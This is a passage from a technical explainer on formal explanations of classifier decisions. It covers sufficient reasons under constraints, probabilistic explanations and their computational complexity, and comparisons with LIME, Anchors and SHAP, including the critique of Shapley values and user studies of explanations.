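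The number of reasons for this board also grew, from 8 without constraints to 11 with the constraint on squares and 46 with the rule about turns, according to an earlier version of the work, *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021).

### Superfluous reasons

The tic-tac-toe example suggests that an explanation with constraints can reflect the constraints more than the classifier. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, identify this as a general problem. In one of their examples, a classifier answers "yes" exactly when A is negative, and the constraint is again A → B. If A and B are both negative, the decision has two sufficient reasons, ¬A and ¬B. The classifier never uses B, but ¬B is sufficient because it implies ¬A under the constraint.

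Taking constraints into account can produce a huge number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a classifier uses only a feature Z, and a constraint makes Z positive exactly when at least 10 of 20 other features are positive. If all 21 features are positive, Z is a sufficient reason, but so is each of the 184,756 sets of 10 other features, even though the classifier uses none of those features.

Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing explanations by coverage, the set of possible instances that satisfy them. They discard an explanation if another sufficient one covers the same instances and more. In the first example, ¬A covers two possible instances and ¬B only one of them, so ¬A remains. In the second, only Z remains. For the head-injury patient, this rule would keep the longer reason and discard the shorter one. If several minimal explanations have the same coverage, a further rule keeps just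 one of them.

Finding such explanations is harder. To reject an explanation, we have to find one with greater coverage, and checking that the new one is sufficient is already a coNP-complete problem. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing an explanation in this way is Π₂ᵖ-complete. (Π₂ᵖ is related to Σ₂ᵖ as coNP is to NP.)

Complicated constraints can make even a very simple classifier hard to explain. Suppose a decision tree tests only Z, and the constraint is "Z is positive or ψ is true", where ψ is any formula about other features. We want to explain a decision for which Z is positive. If no instance satisfies ψ, then Z is always positive and the only sufficient reason is the empty term. Otherwise, the empty term isn't sufficient. We could therefore use a fast method for finding one sufficient reason to decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

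Simpler constraints cause much less difficulty. If the only constraints are ones like "over 40" implies "over 18", for example, we can easily check each path in the tree for contradictions. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) stress in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* that the complexity depends heavily on the kind of constraints.

### Where do the constraints come from?

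Constraints that follow from the meaning of the features are the safest. The PyXAI library can derive these automatically if the user specifies each feature's type, and its documentation, *Theories*, also allows for knowledge supplied by experts.

Another source is the data. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, search datasets for rules that link features, then use these rules to improve and explain the predictions of decision trees and random forests. Such a rule may hold in the dataset but not in the world. As we saw with the German credit data, a dataset may happen to contain no single women who want car loans.

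Cooper and Amgoud also study the extreme version, which treats only the instances in a sample as possible. This makes the computation easy. With n features and m instances, finding a sufficient reason takes O(mn²) time, and finding one by coverage takes O(m²n²). This approach also works for a classifier we can run but can't inspect.

The drawback of checking explanations only against a sample is that explanations of different decisions may contradict each other. Suppose a classifier labels a mouse a mammal because it feeds its young with milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations can be correct for a sample without a platypus, which does both. Ordinary sufficient reasons can't conflict in this way, because an instance that satisfied both would have to get two different decisions.

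If a constraint is wrong, the explanation loses its guarantee without any warning. For example, if a constraint rules out prescribing drugs A and B together but a doctor does so, "drug A" might no longer be a sufficient reason for the decision. Impossible inputs can also be worth examining. Shi and colleagues fixed three pixels and constructed digit images around them that nobody would draw, and these images showed how little their network had learned about the shape of a 0.

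### The same-decision probability

Most unusual completions are possible but rare. The same-decision probability takes their rarity into account. It is the probability that a decision based on some of the feature values would stay the same if we learned the rest. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* recommends it for people deciding whether they know enough to act, such as a doctor considering another test. To use it for explanations, we treat the values in the explanation as known and the others as unknown.

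*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) defines a δ-relevant set as a set of features whose values preserve the decision with probability at least δ when all completions of the other features are equally likely. Other researchers call these sets δ-sufficient reasons or probabilistic abductive explanations, and some allow other distributions.

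An impossible completion has probability zero, so taking constraints into account is equivalent to requiring δ = 1 under a distribution that gives every possible instance positive probability. This requires knowing only which instances are possible, whereas a smaller δ also requires knowing how common they are.

Classifier C1 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) admits Susan, who passed the exam (E), is a first-time applicant (F), has a good GPA (G) and has no work experience (¬W). If all completions are equally likely, the probabilities for some of her values are:

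| Values we fix | Completions admitted | Probability of admission |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 of 16 | 0.44 |
| E | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| E, F | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| E, F, ¬W | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| E, G | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| E, F, G, ¬W | 1 of 1 | 1 |

Susan's only sufficient reason is E ∧ G. If we require a probability of only 0.8, E is enough.

### Why the deletion procedure fails

Fixing F as well as E lowers the probability from 7/8 to 3/4, because being a first-time applicant counts against Susan. This can't happen with ordinary sufficient reasons, since a term that guarantees the decision still guarantees it after we add more of the instance's values. The deletion procedure relies on this property.

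Suppose we run the procedure on Susan's values with δ = 0.8, going through the features in the order E, F, G, W:

1. Without E, the probability is 1/2, so we keep E.
2. Without F, it is 1, so we delete F.
3. Without G, we would have only E and ¬W, with a probability of 3/4, so we keep G.
4. Without ¬W, it is 1, so we delete ¬W.

We end with E and G, although E alone is enough. We kept G at step 3 only because ¬W was still present and lowered the probability. A second pass would delete G.

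In other cases, repeating the procedure doesn't help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features and δ = 5/8. The classifier answers "yes" unless exactly two of the features are positive, and the instance has all three positive. If we delete any one value, the probability falls from 1 to 1/2, so the procedure stops immediately. But if we delete all three, five of the eight completions get a "yes", so the empty set is a correct explanation.

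*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) therefore distinguishes two kinds of minimality. A set of features is locally minimal if deleting any single feature drops it below the required probability, and subset-minimal if no smaller part of it reaches that probability. The two are the same for ordinary sufficient reasons but not for probabilistic ones.

Arenas and colleagues prove that repeated deletion finds a subset-minimal explanation if the classifier is monotone. C1 is monotone if we treat having applied before as the positive value of F, so a second pass works for Susan.

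### How hard are probabilistic explanations to find?

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for a classifier given as a logical formula and any fixed δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete. The NP part is the search through the possible sets. Checking each set is the PP part, because it requires counting instances, as does deciding whether most instances satisfy a formula.

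If we can tolerate errors for sets whose probability is slightly below δ, we can estimate that probability from random completions, which is much easier than exact counting. But finding a small set remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. Returning all the features already gives a factor of at most d, so this result rules out a useful guarantee.

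Decision trees are easier to count with, because we can add up the probabilities of the leaves. Even so, Arenas and colleagues prove two hardness results for them, again assuming P ≠ NP:

- No polynomial-time algorithm finds a *shortest* δ-sufficient reason, whatever fixed δ we choose.
- No polynomial-time algorithm finds a *subset-minimal* one for every δ that a user might ask for.

The second result is more surprising, since ordinary subset-minimal reasons are easy to find for trees. The proof turns a formula with several clauses into a tree whose probability of a "yes" is the expected share of clauses satisfied. Removing a value may make some clauses more likely to be satisfied and others less likely, so choosing which values to remove is a hard combinatorial problem. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the length of the shortest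 δ-sufficient reason is hard for trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

There are some ways around these results. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for trees in which each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. For other trees, they encode the search as a logic problem for a solver. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows how to find a smallest explanation with a number of solver calls logarithmic in the number of features. This is about as many as a binary search over the possible sizes needs, so 1,000 features would take about ten calls. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) covers locally minimal and smallest explanations for decision trees, and locally minimal ones for naive Bayes classifiers.

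### Averaging over all decisions

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that the problem becomes much easier if we explain the whole classifier instead of one decision. They choose a set of features, draw an instance at random, and draw a second with the same values for those features. The set is a *global* δ-sufficient reason if the two instances get the same decision with probability at least δ.

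Adding a feature never lowers this average. For C1 with all instances equally likely, the average is 0.891 when we know E and 0.906 when we know both E and F. Adding F lowers the probability for Susan, but raises it from 7/8 to 1 for people who passed the exam and have applied before.

Deleting features one at a time therefore works again. Bassan and colleagues prove that it finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also does this for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. But finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for a single decision of a neural network or tree ensemble is still NP-hard, even with such a dataset.

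A global reason identifies features that largely determine the classifier's decisions on average. This is useful for deciding what data to collect, but it doesn't explain why Susan was admitted.

### Anchors and expected predictions

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, is a widely used method for explaining single decisions. It runs the classifier on many altered copies of an instance and searches for a short set of conditions under which the prediction stays the same with a target probability, such as 95%. Among the sets that meet the target, it ranks those that apply to more instances higher. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

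*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) describes Anchors as approximating the same-decision probability. But the altered copies of the input that Anchors uses may not resemble real data, and the actual probability can be well below the target.

Wang and colleagues instead learn a distribution from the data and represent it as a probabilistic circuit, a structure that makes many probability calculations fast. The same-decision probability can still be hard to compute, even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes, so they use the expected prediction, the average of the classifier's numerical output over the possible completions. Unlike the same-decision probability, it distinguishes an output of 51% from one of 99%.

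A high expected prediction also guarantees a high same-decision probability. If the classifier answers "yes" when its output is at least T, and its output can't exceed U once we fix the explanation, then

same-decision probability > (expected prediction − T) / (U − T)

With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.9, the decision stays the same with a probability above 0.8. Otherwise the average prediction would be below 0.9, because the prediction is less than 0.5 for every "no" and at most 1 for every "yes".

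To find an explanation with at most k features, Wang and colleagues start with the empty set and add one feature at a time, keeping the best few candidates at each size. This search is fast but may miss the best explanation. They tested it on income data with 11 features and compared the results with the shortest ordinary sufficient reasons, which they found by brute force.

| Explanation | Average number of features | Average same-decision probability |
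|---|---|---|
| Shortest sufficient reason | 4.30 | 1 |
| At most 1 feature | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| At most 2 features | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| At most 3 features | 2.99 | 0.98 |
| At most 4 features | 3.96 | 0.99 |

Giving up 5 percentage points of certainty cut the length of the explanations by more than half. For images of the digits 3 and 5, ten of the 784 pixels were enough for an average probability of 0.99. Some explanations did worse than these averages. Wang and colleagues estimated the probabilities for the images by sampling from the same learned distribution used in the search. If that distribution is a poor model of handwriting, the explanations are less reliable than they appear.

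*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) extends the approach to models that predict a number, using the probability that the prediction stays close to its original value.

### What is lost without certainty

With δ = 0.8, the explanation for Susan's admission is that she passed the exam. It leaves out her GPA, although C1 would have rejected her with a poor one. The omission matters most to Susan, because she is a first-time applicant without work experience. The 7/8 is an average over applicants who passed the exam, most of whom differ from her in one of these respects.

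The same omission undermines the test for bias. If G were a protected feature, Susan's admission would be biased, and her only sufficient reason would show this but the explanation E would not.

Probabilistic explanations can conflict in the same way as sample-based ones. C1 rejects a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has a poor GPA and no work experience. This applicant could reasonably object that passing the exam was the whole explanation for Susan's admission.

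The probabilities also depend heavily on who applies. Suppose that, among applicants who passed the exam, 90% are applying for the first time, 90% have no work experience and 80% have a poor GPA, and that these features are independent. C1 then rejects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 64.8% of them, so the same-decision probability of E falls from 87.5% to 35.2%. E alone is now far from sufficient for Susan's admission, whereas her ordinary sufficient reason, E ∧ G, does not depend on the distribution of applicants.

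For a small classifier like C1, we can give both kinds of explanation. We can tell Susan that passing the exam and having a good GPA guaranteed her admission, and add that 87.5% or 35.2% of applicants who pass the exam get in, depending on the distribution. For large neural networks, finding the exact reason may take too long, so a probabilistic explanation may be the only one available.

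## How do sufficient reasons compare with other explanations, and do they help people?

The best-known tools for explaining single decisions run the classifier on many inputs and summarize its outputs, so they don't need a formula for it. LIME (2016) runs the classifier on altered copies of the instance, fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, and reports the features with the largest weights. SHAP (2017) gives every feature a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the instance and its average output. Anchors, described in the previous section, returns a short set of the instance's feature values that, when held fixed, should keep the decision the same with high probability.

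Darwiche and Hirth suggest viewing LIME and Anchors as approximating sufficient reasons. On this view, we can use a solver to check the explanations these methods give.

### Checking LIME and Anchors

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, call an explanation optimistic if its values don't guarantee the decision, and pessimistic if they do but some of them are unnecessary.

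One of their examples is a small boosted-tree classifier that labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchors explains this with four facts: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. All four are also true of a toad, which the classifier labels an amphibian, so the explanation is optimistic. An exact sufficient reason has six facts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each fact rules out one of the other six classes. The classifier never uses hair or teeth, so half of the Anchors explanation is irrelevant to the decision.

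For the main test, they trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class on five datasets, two about reoffending and one each about income, loans and credit risk. They ran both tools on every distinct instance. LIME needs a target length, so they used the length of an exact sufficient reason for the same instance.

| Dataset | Instances | LIME optimistic | LIME pessimistic | Anchors optimistic | Anchors pessimistic | Average length, Anchors | Average length, sufficient reason |
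|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lengths of the sufficient reasons explain much of the pattern. On the lending dataset, one or two features are usually enough to guarantee the decision, and Anchors finds them. On the german dataset, guaranteeing the decision takes nine features on average, but Anchors gives only about two.

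This test is severe because a single counterexample makes an explanation optimistic, even if the counterexample describes a person who could not exist. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, defines the precision of an explanation as its expected accuracy over a chosen distribution of inputs, so a rule that holds 95% of the time can count as precise and still fail this test. But the developers of Anchors also describe an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the other features irrelevant. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) judges Anchors explanations by that description, and most of them don't meet it.

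Knowing how often an explanation fails would be more informative. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They encoded the classifier and an explanation from Anchors as a logical formula, then used an approximate counter to estimate how many completions get a different decision. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, the chance of a wrong prediction was significant.

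Excluding impossible completions helps the sampling tools. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts rules about which feature values occur together and ignores counterexamples that violate them. With these rules, the share of correct explanations was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME, but the great majority of correct explanations still contained unnecessary features.

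Marques-Silva and colleagues made a less strict comparison on the adult dataset and a spam dataset. They listed all the sufficient reasons for each decision and checked whether the tools picked the features that occur most often in those reasons. Both tools usually did, although Anchors missed all of these features in more than 2,000 instances.

### What a SHAP score measures

SHAP is based on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a decision, we reveal the instance's values one at a time in a random order. Each time, we note the change in the average output over all the ways to fill in the values still hidden. A feature's score is the average change from revealing its value, taken over all possible orders.

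We can work this out for Susan, whom C1 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) admits. If all completions are equally likely, the average output is 7/16 before we know anything about her, and 1 when we know everything. Her scores divide the difference of 0.56 as follows:

| Susan's value | Score |
|---|---|
| Passed the exam (E) | 0.443 |
| Good GPA (G) | 0.234 |
| First-time applicant (F) | −0.057 |
| No work experience (¬W) | −0.057 |

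Her only sufficient reason is E ∧ G. The scores also rank these two features as the most important, but unlike the sufficient reason, they show that the exam contributed almost twice as much as the GPA and that her other two values counted against her.

### Can Shapley scores mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva began a long series of papers against Shapley values with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that exact Shapley values can be inconsistent with this division.

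In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) describe a classifier with four yes/no features, A, B, C and D. It answers "yes" if A is negative and exactly one of the other three is positive. When all four are negative, the answer is "no" and the only sufficient reason is ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D, so A is irrelevant. But A has the largest Shapley score in absolute terms, 0.172, while B, C and D each get −0.120.

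This happens because learning first that A is negative doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, and learning it later also raises the average unless we already know B, C and D. Learning B first raises the average from 3/16 to 1/4, but learning it last lowers the average from 1/2 to 0, so the effects of B partly cancel out.

Cancellation can also give a relevant feature a score of exactly 0. In the formula (Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y), with all three features positive, Z belongs to the sufficient reason X ∧ Z. But its score is 0, because learning Z raises the average when we know only X and lowers it by the same amount when we know only Y.

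Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one decision. This percentage overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 decisions has such a misranking. At most about 10% of all decisions have one, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in only 0.16% of decisions.

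### Replies to the critique

One possible reply is that A's score has the opposite sign from the others, meaning that A counted towards a "yes" but B, C and D outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because A plays no part in either fixing the decision or changing it.

The reply seems better than they allow. A "yes" requires A to be negative, so that value does favour a "yes", even though it makes no difference in this instance. Susan's negative scores are informative in the same way. But the signs can't account for every case, because in 11.7% of the four-feature functions an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one with the same sign.

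Misrankings also occur beyond these toy classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they occur for functions with any number of yes/no features, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds some experiments on publicly available classifiers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe continuous functions with the same problem. These results don't establish how often a doctor or a bank would be misled in practice.

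Létoffé and colleagues quote two researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its wide use and its contributions to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé's team answers that popularity can't establish rigour, and that scientists should reassess the main conclusions drawn with the tool. An occasional misranking does little harm to a scientist who uses SHAP to choose which hypotheses to test and then tests them, but an applicant who gets a SHAP score as the explanation for a rejection has no later test to catch the error.

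Much of the dispute is about what "importance" means. A Shapley score measures how far a feature's value moved the average output, while relevance concerns what the decision depends on. The mistake is to read a Shapley score as a measure of relevance. Papers that recommend the scores have encouraged this reading by stating that a feature without influence gets a score of 0.

A separate problem is that the SHAP program usually only estimates the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its rankings with rankings based on exact scores for decision trees trained on six small datasets. The two rankings agreed completely for only 113 of 3,200 instances.

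### Corrected scores

The critics have since tried to repair the scores by changing what the formula averages. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a revised version of the 2023 paper, illustrates one reason for this with an example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student, and 0, 4 or 7 for the others, depending on where they are from and what they study. For an honours student from a city who studies science, being an honours student is the only sufficient reason for the prediction. Yet being an honours student scores 0, while being from a city scores 0.083 and studying science scores −0.5. The scores depend on the sizes of the numbers 0, 4 and 7, although these only distinguish predictions that the student didn't get.

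*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a first repair, which replaces the output with 1 if the prediction is the same as the instance's and 0 if it isn't, so the sizes no longer matter. But this turns every classifier into a yes/no classifier, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) notes that these already have the problems described above.

Under the current proposal, a set of features has the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit whenever adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares this to measures of voting power, which credit a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

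Greg's sufficient reasons are E ∧ ¬F and E ∧ W. His corrected scores are 2/3 for the exam, 1/6 each for having applied before and for work experience, and 0 for his poor GPA. A feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Susan's corrected scores are 1/2 for the exam, 1/2 for her GPA and 0 for the rest. They no longer show that the exam raised the average output more than the GPA did, or that anything counted against her.

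Exact corrected scores must also be hard to compute, because we could use them to decide whether a feature occurs in any sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate them with a program called nuSHAP, which samples the orders in which features are revealed. For complex classifiers, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so the scores are not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

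They compared the five highest-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits, about 0.3 to 0.4 for the adult dataset and 0.84 for iris. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is true of the digits but not of iris. nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average to explain a digit and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

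### The case for sampling and scores

Sampling tools such as Anchors and LIME need only the ability to run the classifier. A customer, journalist or regulator who can send inputs to a company's model can use them, but can't compile the model or give its weights to a solver. Sample-based versions of sufficient reasons also work without access to the model's internals, but they don't guarantee that a reason holds for every input.

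These tools can also handle much larger models, because the computation they need depends on how many times they run the classifier, not on how hard the classifier is to reason about. Zhang and Darwiche acknowledge that this approach can scale better, although it gives only approximate explanations. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) calls rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors a myth. But in his chart of progress up to 2022, he lists neural networks as a case where exact methods were ineffective in practice. The later verifiers can handle larger networks, but usually with a weaker guarantee.

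Sampling has no such advantage for simple classifiers. In tests by Marques-Silva and colleagues, their exact method for naive Bayes classifiers was much faster than Anchors and SHAP, which took an average of 1.55 and 99.58 seconds per explanation, respectively.

Sampling is also a problem because the explanation depends on which inputs the tool draws. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many variants of LIME that sample differently, including one that estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. Users have to choose among them, usually without an exact answer to compare them with.

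Finally, a sufficient reason doesn't show how much each feature value matters. A value is either included or not, so one that contributes slightly looks the same as one that nearly determines the decision alone. If a decision depends a little on each of 50 features, a sufficient reason might list 40 of them in no order, while a score would rank them. This seems to be the best argument for scores, and the critics partly accept it, since they are now developing scores themselves.

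### Which reason should a person see?

A decision can have thousands of sufficient reasons, and dozens of them can tie for shortest. One simple way to choose among them is to leave the features that matter most to the person until the end of the deletion procedure, since it tends to keep the features it tests last.

Ignatiev and colleagues use the same idea to repair optimistic explanations. They first try to delete the features outside the explanation, then those inside it. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation keeps two of the original four facts, "no milk" and "no fins".

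Audemard and colleagues go further in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022), where they start from a model of the recipient's preferences and compute only the explanations that rank best under it. In their experiments with random forests, there could be far fewer preferred explanations than explanations overall.

It also matters who chooses the reason. In the earlier example of a bank that refuses loans to all women and to anyone unemployed, an unemployed woman's refusal has two sufficient reasons, her sex and her unemployment. If the bank may pick which one to give her, it will presumably pick her unemployment. Anyone free to choose a helpful reason can also choose one that makes them look good, so a person who suspects bias needs the complete reason, or at least the right to ask whether a particular feature occurs in any of the sufficient reasons.

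A different way to choose among explanations is to list the properties they should have and work out which methods have them. Amgoud and Ben-Naim did this in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022) for methods that explain a class in general instead of one instance. Two of their axioms are incompatible. Keeping one leads to methods that return sufficient reasons, while keeping the other leads to necessary reasons. They also show that methods that work from a limited set of inputs, which they study as an abstraction of LIME and Anchors, violate an axiom that rules out incorrect explanations. Such results can show what a method guarantees, but experiments are needed to find out whether the guarantee helps people.

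### Do such explanations help?

Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested two related kinds of explanation in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with different automatic explanations, then answered questions about how it worked. Explanations of why the system had produced its output led to better understanding and more trust, while explanations of why it had not produced another output led to less understanding than the first kind. This is mildly encouraging for sufficient reasons, which also explain why a system produced its output.

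The paper that introduced Anchors reports a study of 26 users who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The users saw explanations from Anchors or LIME and then predicted what the classifier would do with new inputs. They were generally more accurate with Anchors, and faster. Users can see when a rule applies, but they have to guess how far from the original instance they can rely on a list of weights.

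In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 participants advice on insulin doses from a computer system, with a rule-based explanation, an example-based explanation or none. The rule-based explanations slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to make participants more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

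None of these studies compared exact sufficient reasons with approximate ones, so we can't tell from them whether the logical guarantee itself helps anyone. A sufficient reason guarantees only what the classifier will answer, but the insulin study suggests that readers could easily mistake this for a guarantee that the answer is right.

### Behaviour, mechanism and cause

Sufficient reasons depend only on the decision function, not on how the classifier computes it. This makes them useful to a rejected applicant, who cares about what the classifier does, but less useful to an engineer who wants to know which neurons detect a feature or where in the network an error arises.

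Sufficient reasons also don't explain why a classifier learned its function. In the study of real and computer-generated digits, the explanation identified a pixel near the edge but didn't show that its influence came from the training images.

A sufficient reason explains why the classifier gave its answer, which is a separate question from what caused the outcome in the world. The pregnancy classifier reduces to S ∨ (U ∧ B), so a positive result on test S is a sufficient reason for the answer "yes". The test result doesn't make the patient pregnant, and altering it could change the classifier's answer without changing her condition. Similarly, knowing why a classifier predicts that a patient will recover from a head injury isn't enough for a doctor to work out which treatment would help. The doctor also needs evidence about the effects of treatment, which the classifier's formula doesn't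 contain.
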